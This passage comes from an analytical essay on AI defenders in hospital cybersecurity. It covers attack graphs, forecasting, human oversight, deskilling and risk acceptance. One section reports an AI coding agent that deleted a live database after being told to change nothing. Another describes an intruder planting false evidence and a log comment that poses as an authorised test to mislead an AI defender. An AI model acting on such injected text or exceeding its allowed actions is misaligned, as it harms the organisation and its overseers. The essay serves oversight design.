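| Digest written by fixed rules | 3 | 15 | 20.0% |
| Digest written by a language model | 6 | 14 | 42.9% |

The abstract's claim that the digest raised success from 20 to 42.9 percent therefore compares two kinds of digest. The improvement over no guidance is larger, but the sample is small. If guidance made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in nine.

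The researchers also ran attack-and-defence matches on two challenges rated "very easy". A team that guided only its defender won 57 percent of matches against an unguided team and lost 29 percent on one challenge, and won 25 percent and lost 15 percent on the other. A team that guided only its attacker lost more often than it won on both. The researchers suspect that the guided attackers fixated on routes that had stopped working, which is a good reason to be wary of detailed plans against an opponent who adapts. The best design gave a team's attacker and defender one shared graph. It beat the unguided team 52 percent to 29 on one challenge, the source of the paper's "roughly 2:1", but only 38 to 33 on the other.

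Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe these agents as reasoning beyond human ability, but no people took part in the matches or the Shellshock test. The paper compares models with human experts only at drawing attack graphs. Models from 2024 and 2025 found 70 to 90 percent of the steps that experts had marked, and worked at least 60 times as fast. The calculated strategy protects only against routes on the graph, so any missing steps can leave routes undefended. An expert who adds one forgotten maintenance account to the graph could improve the defense more than a better equilibrium calculation would.

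### Forecasting the news and forecasting an attacker

Professional forecasters offer a more direct comparison between people and AI at prediction. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

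Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells the work of human forecasters and so has an interest in the answer, disputes it in *Not So Fast*. In one of its examples, an AI that relied on market data would have changed its forecast with the market, while Good Judgment's forecasters hardly changed theirs and were right. This matters for security because if an AI defender reacts to every new signal in the same way, an intruder can steer it by producing signals.

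The larger problem is that most forecasting questions don't involve an opponent. A typical one in Metaculus's spring tournament asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Tesla doesn't change its deliveries in response to the bots' forecasts. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. That advice works for car deliveries, but an intruder who knows that the defender expects nothing unusual can avoid suspicious activity until the attack is ready.

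Forecasting skill probably carries over best to questions about attackers as a group, such as which newly published flaws criminals will exploit this month, because no single criminal chooses targets to make one hospital's forecast wrong. It may carry over less well to predicting what an intruder will do if an analyst cuts off the account they are using. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts of this kind among the remaining challenges.

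### An intruder who writes for the AI

The intruder at the hospital wants the archive of scans and knows that an AI is defending it. On the billing server, the intruder leaves tools and file names typical of a gang that attacks payment systems, then starts a noisy search of the machine. The AI reads all of this, as well as a comment the intruder has attached to the maintenance session saying that it is an authorised test of the scanner backups.

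Before seeing the gang's traces, the AI considers billing and the archive equally likely targets. Such traces turn up in 80 percent of real attacks on billing and, if nobody fakes them, in 2 percent of attacks on the archive. The probability that billing is the target is then

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.02) ≈ 98 percent

and the AI turns its attention to the billing server. But suppose one in three intruders who want the archive would plant these traces. They would then appear in about 35 percent of attacks on the archive, and the probability that billing is the target would drop to

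0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.35) ≈ 70 percent

Billing is still the best guess. But if losing the archive would be five times as bad, the hospital should now protect the archive first, because a 30 percent chance of the larger loss outweighs a 70 percent chance of the smaller one. An AI can easily do this arithmetic, but it's hard to estimate how many intruders plant evidence, and human analysts don't have good figures for that either.

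A human reviewer could phone the manufacturer, using the number in the contract, and learn that nobody had scheduled a test. The call would be more useful than any further log reading because the intruder could not have written the manufacturer's answer. The reviewer is also unlikely to follow instructions in a log comment, whereas language models sometimes treat text they read as instructions. How well they resist manipulation seems to depend a good deal on the model, since results varied widely between defending models in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a contest between AI attackers and AI defenders.

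The same intruder could deceive her. If she sees only the AI's summary, "gang attack on billing, 98 percent", she has no basis for disagreeing. If she dealt with that gang last year, the planted tools may convince her faster than they convinced the AI. If the intruder has taken over the manufacturer's help desk, the person who answers her call may confirm the story. In each case, her review adds a delay and a false sense of safety.

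The hospital is protected by evidence the intruder can't reach. Often the easiest way to get that evidence is for a person to make a phone call. An AI could also get it if the hospital gave it an unalterable copy of the logs and permission to contact suppliers. That would weaken the case for a human reviewer here, although a person would still be useful if she and the AI were fooled by different things.

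### Who says what a loss is worth

The AI could not have learned from the hospital's network that losing the archive would be five times as bad as losing billing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that a full account of the threats also needs a list of what is valuable and an analysis of the effect on the business, which their attack graphs leave out. CyberArena's organisers also had to decide what mattered, and they gave equal weight to breaking into the opponent's service, protecting one's own and keeping it running. A hospital would give no weight to breaking into anyone's service and a great deal to keeping the wards running, so it might prefer a different agent from the one that won.

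Part of deciding what to protect is prediction. An AI could estimate how many appointments the hospital would cancel without its scan system, or how long it would take to restore the archive, and it may well do this better than the staff. But it can't work out in the same way how many cancelled appointments would be as bad as one leaked psychiatric record, because that depends on what the hospital's managers and patients care about.

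The hospital could still delegate much of this by telling the AI its preferences, perhaps through interviews with managers about specific trade-offs. If a manager would accept four hours without the scan system, but not five, to remove a 1 percent chance of losing the archive, then that manager values the archive at between 400 and 500 hours of downtime. From a few dozen such answers, the AI could rank the hospital's systems and apply the ranking at night, probably more consistently than a tired duty manager would. It could also predict what the board would want in a case nobody had discussed, and the hospital could check such predictions by asking the board afterwards.

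Some problems would remain no matter how well the AI did this. The head of radiology and the finance director will give different answers, and someone has to decide whose answer takes priority. The answers also go out of date, since a delay that is acceptable in July may be dangerous during a flu epidemic. An intruder can also alter a stored list of priorities, for example by moving the archive to the bottom.

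So people can let an AI apply their preferences much more safely than they can give it the authority to set and change them. This is mostly because the losses fall on the hospital and its patients, so the AI has no right to decide for them which losses matter most, even if it predicts every attack perfectly. Apart from formally accepting the remaining risk, the hospital's managers might spend only a few hours each quarter answering the AI's questions and correcting its ranking, and none of them would need to be a security specialist.

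## Supervising autonomous defenders and staying able to step in

If the hospital's managers give an AI their priorities and let it defend the network by itself at night, someone still has to decide what it may do, notice when it goes wrong and fix the problem.

The supervisor starts by listing the actions the AI may take. The AI might be allowed to lock staff accounts but never to delete anything. The supervisor then sets approval thresholds, the points at which the AI has to stop and ask. Locking one account might need no approval, while locking more than 20 in an hour would, since that many locks means either a serious attack or a serious mistake. Thresholds should depend on what the AI does, not on how many requests a person makes. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out that a single request to an AI tool can set off many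 hidden steps, which weakens oversight even though a person started it. The paper also notes that approval guards only against accidents, because someone with bad intentions can approve the harm.

The supervisor watches what the AI does and what it leaves alone, since a night without alerts may only mean that a sensor has failed. To intervene, she can veto one action, narrow the AI's limits or stop it completely. She then reverses the damage by unlocking accounts and reconnecting machines, which is much easier if somebody has practised it. Finally, she reviews which actions were wrong, what caused them and whether the limits should change. She can set limits and review actions during office hours, but she may have to watch and intervene at 3 a.m., with a few minutes to decide.

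### An account, a server and a plant

The right arrangement depends on what the AI is about to do:

| Action | Person approves each action (in the loop) | Person watches and can intervene (on the loop) | People learn afterwards (out of the loop) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking an account | The intruder keeps working until someone answers | The block starts at once and expires unless an analyst renews it | A doctor locked out by mistake may have nobody to call |
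| Isolating a server | Suits servers that are hard to reconnect | Suits servers that staff have practised restoring | A ward may lose a service before anyone knows why |
| Shutting down a plant | Works if the process can safely wait several minutes | Works if an operator has time to veto the shutdown | Suits failures that develop within seconds |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* would let a machine block a source of traffic without approval, provided the block expires automatically. It would let a machine isolate a live server by itself only where someone has tested automatic restoration. When a plant's control system behaves oddly, it would limit the AI to giving advice, because an intruder may have shaped the AI's baseline for normal behaviour.

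Long before AI, plant engineers had to decide when a shutdown should be automatic. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. If the process can run for several minutes while an operator works out what is happening, the operator can decide what to do. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that and a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

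Bainbridge was writing about shutdowns in response to faults, but an attacker may want to trigger one. If an AI stops a plant whenever the readings look dangerous, an intruder who can fake the readings can stop production at will. Giving the emergency shutdown its own sensors, which neither the AI nor the intruder can reach over the network, would avoid much of this problem.

### From actor to supervisor

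Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect security experts to go from doing the work, to operating the AI that does it, to supervising the AI's strategy. Their account follows the development of tools in their own field. In PentestGPT, a 2023 system, the AI suggested commands, and a person ran them and checked the output. In CAI, the AI runs the commands itself, and human oversight is optional. They think supervisors will need to understand the AI's limits and recognise when to intervene, without immersing themselves in the details.

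Training and certification bodies describe the new job in similar terms. In an opinion piece, ISC2 (2026) predicts a move from processing alerts to "decision engineering". SANS expects analysts to become generalists who approve the work of several specialised agents, and warns that they will still have to know whether that work is correct. Both organisations sell to security workers, so they have a commercial interest in these predictions. More importantly, their predictions don't show that people can do the new job.

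Bainbridge's classic objection is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then gives the operator the "impossible task" of checking that it is working. If the computer weighs more factors more quickly than the operator can, the operator can't follow its decisions in real time. And if the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

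Suppose a hospital's AI proposes isolating a server because of 40 faint signals scattered across three weeks of logs. An analyst has two minutes to decide, but checking the signals would take days. Approving means trusting the AI, but overruling a system that is usually right can easily make the results worse than leaving it alone. She also can't rely fully on the AI's own explanation, because current methods for monitoring AI systems are imperfect.

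The objection is strongest when the AI reports that nothing is wrong. If it isolates a server and attaches the malicious program it found there to its report, a much less skilled analyst can run the program on a spare machine and see what it does. But if it allows 9,000 logins, nobody can confirm that all of them were legitimate without repeating the AI's work. So people may be able to supervise many of a superhuman defender's actions while knowing little about what it has missed.

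### Checking a stronger system

One option is to let the AI act freely only where its mistakes are easy to undo. The supervisor then doesn't need to know beforehand whether the AI is right to lock an account, as long as she can unlock it when the owner complains. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a 2025 trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The company recovered the data from a snapshot. The vendor responded by separating live data from test data and making restoration easier, which protects customers even when an agent ignores its instructions.

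Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. The hospital can reconnect a server in a minute, but it can't undo the delay in a patient's care if nobody could read scans for an hour while the server was offline. An action that is harmless once may also do serious damage when the AI repeats it 500 times. And reversing the AI's actions doesn't undo attacks it failed to stop, because stolen records can't be made private again.

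Another reply is to have something else check the AI. This works only if the checker fails in different places. In the notation of *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, simplified a little, the chance that a flaw gets past both is

P = (average b × average t) + covariance of b and t

where b is the chance that the first system makes the error in a given situation, and t is the chance that the checker misses it. The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both. To measure the overlap, the hospital could compare how often the checker misses the AI's own errors with how often it misses errors that somebody else planted. If it misses 30 percent of the AI's errors but only 10 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the check is much weaker than the planted errors suggest.

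Using several AI models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. The same paper cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had coding agents write 48 versions of one program. Taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In a different experiment, combining five models gave less than half the improvement that independent models would have given. Other research found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, so this kind of check may weaken as people come to need it most. Conventional test programs and mathematical proofs don't share a model's blind spots, but they can only check what somebody has specified, so they wouldn't reveal that the hospital forgot to list the blood bank among its critical systems.

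People can lose their independence too. If an analyst reads the AI's verdict first, she may adopt its assumptions and miss whatever it missed. The paper therefore recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. This precaution seems easy to adopt, although it slows each review.

### Ten thousand actions a day

An AI that takes 10,000 actions a day would need

10,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 hours

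of review a day if a person spent half a minute on each. That would occupy 12 people working seven-and-a-half-hour shifts, and 30 seconds is barely enough time to read an alert.

Auditing a random sample is more practical than approving every action. Suppose the AI takes 10,000 actions a day and 1 percent of them are wrong. If auditors pick 300 actions at random and spend ten minutes on each, they need 50 hours. The sample will contain about three errors, and if careful auditors catch 90 percent, they will find about 2.7. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* hypothesizes that at high volume such audits catch more errors than approving every action does. On these figures, that is true only if the hurried approvers catch fewer than 2.7 of the 100 errors. People can get that careless, but nobody has tested the hypothesis directly.

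More importantly, an auditor who spends ten minutes on a sampled action may have enough time to find out why an error happened. If one faulty rule causes 60 of the 100 daily errors, the auditors have about an 80 percent chance of catching at least one of those 60 on the first day. Correcting the rule then prevents all 60 from recurring. A person approving an action every 30 seconds might notice that something looks wrong, but has no time to trace the cause.

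The audit comes after the action, though, so it can't prevent the first mistake. If one of the 10,000 actions is disastrous, a random sample has only a 3 percent chance of including it. The limits have to rule out such actions in advance, and auditors should always review the most consequential actions.

The supervisor can also judge the defender by its results. The hospital could hire testers to break in without warning and measure how long the AI takes to contain them, how many staff it locks out by mistake and how many hours of service the wards lose. She can read those numbers without following the AI's reasoning. But defenders often get no clear signal of success, as Chismon argued, and measures can be misleading. If operators judge an AI by the number of complaints, it can do well by blocking hardly anyone.

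### How much review is best?

A mathematical model supports the view that reviewing everything can do harm. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, imagine three detection systems that raise alerts and a team of analysts with limited time. The analysts review a random share of the alerts and dismiss those they think are false. The machine acts on all the rest. In simplified notation,

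attacks acted on = D × (1 − r × m)

harmless events acted on = F × (1 − r × c)

Here D is the share of attacks that raise an alert (98.4 percent in the simulation), F is the share of harmless events that do (14.3 percent), and r is the share of alerts the analysts review. The analysts wrongly dismiss a share m of the real attacks they see (10 percent) and correctly dismiss a share c of the false alarms (95 percent).

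| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

With little human review, the machine stops nearly every attack but also disrupts a lot of legitimate work. Full review prevents most of that disruption, but the analysts then dismiss one real attack in ten. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best level of oversight is somewhere in between.

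The equations don't quite support that conclusion. For 10,000 events, of which 200 are attacks (the rate used in the simulation), full review lets through about 20 more attacks than no review and wrongly blocks about 1,330 fewer harmless events. These effects cancel out if a missed attack is as bad as 68 wrongful blocks. The hospital should review nothing if a missed attack is worse than that, and everything if it is less bad. Each extra percentage point of review has the same effect, so a middle level is never better than both extremes if the harm from each type of error stays constant.

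When analysts tire, it is best for them to review some alerts but not all. Suppose they wrongly dismiss almost no attacks when they review only a few alerts, but 20 percent when they review them all, with the error rate rising steadily in between. If a missed attack is as bad as 50 wrongful blocks, the best share to review is about a third. Aljumaily and colleagues mention fatigue as something to add to the model later.

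Partial review also makes sense because some mistaken actions do more harm than others. Wrongly blocking an account is a nuisance, so a missed attack may well be worse than 68 wrongful blocks, in which case review does more harm than good. Wrongly shutting down a plant may cost millions, so it makes sense for a person to review every proposed shutdown. An organisation that applies the model separately to each kind of action will review every case of some kinds and none of others, so its overall level of review will be moderate.

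The evidence for all this comes from simulation with illustrative numbers. The model also assumes that the machine's response always works and that analysts can only dismiss alerts, never find attacks the machine missed. These assumptions guarantee that more review lowers detection. If automatic blocking sometimes failed and analysts noticed, the case for human review would be stronger.

### Setting the limits in advance

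*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a way to decide action by action, which it calls bounded autonomy. An accountable person sets the machine's limits in advance, in what the paper calls an "action envelope". Below the three loop arrangements, the framework adds a level at which the machine only advises and one at which people do the work by hand. Five properties of an action decide how much autonomy the machine may have:

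- how much harm a wrong action would do
- how quickly someone could undo it
- whether the decision has to come faster than a competent person could review it
- whether anything independent of the AI can check it
- whether an attacker could influence the information it rests on

An AI defender can sort and rank alerts without supervision because this changes nothing on the network. It can block traffic on its own while a person monitors it and can step in, but a person must approve every change to login code. Some decisions always stay with people, including whether to change the limits on what the AI may do on its own, accept the remaining risk, replace an AI model or switch off a safeguard.

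The framework also distinguishes three roles. The operator approves individual actions, the supervisor adjusts the limits on what the system may do and can halt it, and the accountable owner sets policy and answers for the result. An operator who lacks the skill, information or time to judge an action doesn't count as oversight. By that standard, many products sold with a "human in the loop" probably have no oversight, although the person nominally in charge may still be blamed.

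This is a good reply to the demand that people approve everything, because it lets them make their judgements when they have time to think. It only partly answers Bainbridge's objection. The supervisor no longer has to match the AI's decisions one by one, but she does have to foresee which combinations of permitted actions could do damage, and a stronger AI may find some that she never imagined.

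The paper's rules also have gaps. It defines on-the-loop work as reversible, yet its decision table would also allow an urgent, irreversible action if an independent check exists. If an action falls outside the envelope and can't wait for approval, the machine isn't allowed to take it. That could be harmful when an attack on a plant unfolds in seconds, and the paper acknowledges that physical systems need separate treatment. It reports no new experiment and leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) finds that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security operations.

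### When people stop checking

Automation complacency is the decline in checking that follows when a machine is usually right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* relies on research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found this complacency in experts as well as novices and found that training did little to prevent it. People became more vigilant when the machine's reliability varied.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the related problem of automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. An approval screen with a large "accept" button and a long form for refusals would encourage the same behaviour.

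The evidence is more encouraging for professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in their tasks, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that gave experts realistic work found much weaker bias or none. Security analysts have more reason to care about their work than those online workers, but they also work nights and see thousands of similar alerts, so it would be rash to assume they are immune.

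The closest evidence from security comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which is based on more than a year of fieldwork in a security operations centre. Researchers built an AI companion there, and analysts used it during the last four months. The analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90 percent of cases, and they became more comfortable trusting it as they shaped it to their needs.

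A reuse rate of 90 percent could mean the analysts were complacent, but if the AI's output was right 95 percent of the time, they may have been slightly too sceptical. To tell which, a manager would have to know how often the AI was wrong and whether the analysts rejected the right cases. Analysts who never overrule an AI that is sometimes wrong are clearly not reviewing its output, but even those who overrule it at the right rate may be rejecting the wrong cases.

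### Bainbridge's irony

Complacent people miss mistakes they could have found. Bainbridge was more worried that automation would leave people unable to find them. Skills decline without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may no longer be skilled at doing its job. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

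Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they forget what they are taught in a classroom if they don't practice it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

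An operator also needs to know the current state of the system. In manually run plants, operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. An analyst whom the AI wakes at night for one decision doesn't get that time. She may be excellent at handling intrusions but not know that the hospital she is defending replaced its mail server on Tuesday.

Watching the machine more closely doesn't keep people ready to step in. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful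 automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Switching to manual also kept the operators in practice, though the plant presumably ran less well.

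Her argument applies well to security, except that the operators she wrote about had to take over by hand, while a hospital whose AI defender fails could switch to another company's AI. That reduces the need for manual skill, unless the same flaw, outage or attacker disables both AIs.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. After the centres began using AI for some colonoscopies, the share of unassisted ones in which the doctor found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season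 could explain some of the decline.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before they used AI and 27.2 percent after the researchers took it away. Three of them improved and three got worse.

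In Poland, doctors switched back and forth between procedures with and without AI. In Norway, the researchers removed the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after AI is removed. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the 95 percent confidence interval, which is not adjusted for differences between patients, runs from a 24 percent reduction in the odds of finding a growth to a 12 percent increase. The reduction estimated in Poland was 31 percent, so a lasting effect of that size looks unlikely, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. A smaller loss remains possible.

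For programmers, the better evidence is about skills they never learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, the group with AI averaged 50 percent on a later quiz, while the group without it averaged 67 percent. The largest gap was on debugging, which is worrying because a supervisor has to recognise when code is wrong. Anthropic sells AI assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

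How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. InfoQ (2026) reports that, among the trial's 52 mostly junior engineers, those who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. The engineers chose their own approach, so part of the difference may reflect who was keener to learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes the same pattern in trials with 1,222 participants in total, where AI harmed later unaided performance mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised unaided test scores, mostly among people who used it for explanations.

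People who delegate may also remember less about what they build. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI finished one task in about half the time. Immediately after the session, 48 percent of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85 percent of students who worked without AI. An engineer who let an AI configure the hospital's network may have similar trouble remembering its setup when the network fails, even if her general skills are intact.

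Research has not yet produced a comparable measurement for security analysts. The operations-centre study recorded how analysts used the companion but did not test their unaided skills before and after. Boughton and Reid, in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, surveyed 58 professionals about AI's effects on the workforce, but people are poor judges of skills they haven't recently had to use. Goldfarb (2026), in *Is AI Making Us Worse at Cybersecurity?*, warns that overreliance could erode critical thinking, but this is a practitioner's opinion. The argument that AI deskills security analysts therefore rests mainly on Bainbridge's reasoning and on evidence from other professions. It is strong enough to justify testing analysts without AI, which would cost little.

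If analysts do lose skill, Aljumaily and colleagues' model suggests that the loss could reinforce itself. Less accurate analysts make human review less worthwhile, so an organisation would send more alerts straight to the machine, and the analysts would get even less practice.

### Drills, rotations and apprenticeships

Manual drills are the most direct remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator where that was impractical. The hospital should keep its defender running, but analysts could practice by working through a copy of last week's alerts without AI and comparing their answers with what turned out to be true. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a system normally behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one, such as a cyber range that closely copies the hospital's network.

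Managers have to score analysts on how they do in these drills without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's results on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they later did on their own. A hospital that judged its analysts by their assisted work could easily think they were ready to take over when they weren't.

Drills prepare people best for failures that someone has foreseen. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. An incident exercise where everyone knows the script has the same weakness. A better exercise might remove the AI, the staff directory and one of the log sources without warning, so that the team has to work out what it can still trust.

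Planted errors can keep reviewers alert between drills, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends them. If a reviewer sees 100 decisions a day and the AI is wrong once in 1,000, she will see a real error about every ten days. Adding two planted errors a day makes errors 21 times as common and lets the hospital measure how many she catches. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the computer. The hospital could reduce this danger by planting errors only in the review queue, telling the reviewer about each one right afterwards, and counting how often she rejects sound decisions.

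The paper also recommends halt drills, in which someone actually stops the AI and measures how long it takes. The drills need much less security expertise than taking over the defence. They may reveal that staff can't reach the stop button because it is on a network the AI has isolated.

Rotations give people longer periods of hands-on work. An analyst might supervise the AI for nine months of the year and spend the other three rebuilding systems or attacking the hospital's own network in authorised tests. This fits Bainbridge's view that people learn a system by acting on it. The Norwegian result gives some hope that unaided work restores lost skill, but the researchers didn't observe any doctors losing skill and then regaining it. If AI also takes over the rebuilding and testing, rotation will work only if the hospital creates practice that it doesn't otherwise need.

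Junior analysts used to learn by sorting simple alerts, and the value of that work covered at least part of the cost of training them. AI takes over those alerts first. An employer that still wants experienced supervisors in ten years therefore has to pay beginners to repeat work AI has already done, and will be tempted to leave that expense to someone else.

AI could improve the training itself. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures, though it was retrospective and covered only six doctors. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48 percent higher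 during practice but 17 percent lower in an exam taken without it. An AI tutor designed to make students engage with the problem raised practice scores by 127 percent without lowering exam scores.

A security apprentice could use a similar tutor. She would decide whether an alert was real and write down her reasons before seeing the AI's answer and asking it to explain. With a large archive of solved cases, she might see more kinds of attack in six months than her predecessors did in several years. Nobody has yet shown that this produces an analyst who can run an incident alone. Although the mathematics tutor prevented harm, its students did no better in the exam than those who had never used AI.

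How much of this training a hospital should pay for depends on what it would do without its AI. If it plans to switch to a second supplier's defender, a few people need to know when and how to switch. If it plans to disconnect the network and run the wards on paper, nurses need to practise as much as analysts do. It needs a team of practised defenders only if it plans to keep the network running and fight the intruder by hand. Even a well-drilled team might lose to an attacker with a superhuman AI, so the first two plans will be the better investment for many hospitals.

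## Accepting risk and answering for failures

Once the hospital's managers have said how bad each loss would be, someone has to decide which risks the hospital will accept. Accepting a risk means knowingly leaving it in place, for example by keeping an old scanner in use after its maker stops supplying patches. AI can do most of the work leading up to this decision. The case for leaving the decision itself to people rests less on their skill than on their right to expose patients to a risk and their duty to answer for the result.

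### From finding a risk to reviewing it

Detailed EU rules for financial firms, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, set out a full procedure for accepting risks. They don't apply to hospitals, but the same steps would work for the scanner:

1. Identify the risk. The scanner has a known vulnerability and a connection to the archive.
2. Estimate how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do.
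3. Compare the options, such as isolating the scanner, replacing it or leaving it alone.
4. Decide. If the remaining risk is above the limit the organisation has set for itself, only someone with assigned authority may accept it.
5. Record the accepted risk in an inventory, with the reason for accepting it.
6. Review it at least once a year, checking whether the risk has changed, whether new remedies exist and whether the original reason still holds.

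An AI could do every step here except the fourth, and it would probably do the sixth better than people do. Under an annual review, a change like the one that made PHP's old bugs urgent can go unnoticed for months, but an AI could recheck every accepted risk each night.

The risk owner has the authority to accept, reduce or transfer the risk. For the scanner, this might be the chief operating officer, who controls the budget for replacing it. The security chief only advises, and the board, as the accountability holder, has to answer if things go wrong.

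Separating these responsibilities prevents a conflict of interest. If the security chief picks the hospital's AI defender, accepts the risk of using it and reports on how well it works, the board may never learn that it was a bad choice. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires most financial firms to assign oversight of technology risk to a suitably independent control function. FMA's *DORA*, guidance from the Austrian financial regulator, lets the security chief perform that function if the post is independent enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* extends the principle to AI by barring members of the team that builds or operates the models from accepting the remaining risk.

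An AI could do most of the security chief's advising without becoming the risk owner, because giving advice doesn't require authority over the scanner.

### What the expected loss leaves out

In an invented example, a patch for the hospital's archive server is ready on Thursday. If the hospital waits for its next regular outage window, there is a 5 percent chance that an attacker exploits the flaw first and causes a $4 million loss. If it patches now, there is a 2 percent chance that the patch fails and causes a $3 million outage. The expected losses are

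waiting: 0.05 × $4,000,000 = $200,000

patching now: 0.02 × $3,000,000 = $60,000

An AI can calculate this, as well as how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the answer. Waiting is cheaper only if the chance of an attack is below 1.5 percent or the chance of a failed patch is above 6.7 percent. If neither is plausible and the dollar figures cover everything that matters, a person has nothing left to decide.

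But the $3 million may not include the harm to patients whose emergency scans are delayed. If the managers consider an outage worse than losing $10 million, and the figure for the attack stays the same, the hospital should wait, because 2 percent of $10 million is already $200,000.

Expected losses also ignore how large a loss the hospital could survive. It could isolate the server until Sunday and patch it then, when a failure would cost only $1 million. Say that isolation costs $50,000 in postponed scans, the chance of the $4 million attack falls to 0.5 percent, and the patch still fails 2 percent of the time. The expected cost is

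$50,000 + $20,000 + $20,000 = $90,000

This is $30,000 more than patching now, but it reduces the chance of losing $3 million or more from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. A hospital with large reserves should probably patch now, but one that a $3 million loss would bankrupt might choose to pay the extra.

These choices require little security expertise. The head of radiology knows how a delayed scan affects a patient, and the finance director knows how much money is in reserve.

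Security expertise matters much more for judging the 5 percent estimate. If the AI had put the chance of an attack at 1 percent, the expected loss from waiting would have been $40,000, and a sensible risk owner would have waited. So a risk owner who can't question the estimate has little influence over the outcome, despite having the authority to decide. The estimate needs an independent check. The security chief could provide it, but a second AI with a good record on such forecasts might do it better.

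### What the law asks of people

European and American laws make people and companies answer for a great deal of security, but they require surprisingly few human decisions:

| Law | Decisions it requires | What else it imposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | The management body approves the security measures | Oversight by managers, personal liability and fines |
| DORA (EU) | The management body sets the tolerance for risk and approves the main plans | Responsibility for outsourced work |
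| Securities disclosure rules (US) | The company judges whether an incident is important to investors | Prompt disclosure of important incidents |
| AI Act (EU) | Two people confirm a match in remote biometric identification | People must be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems |

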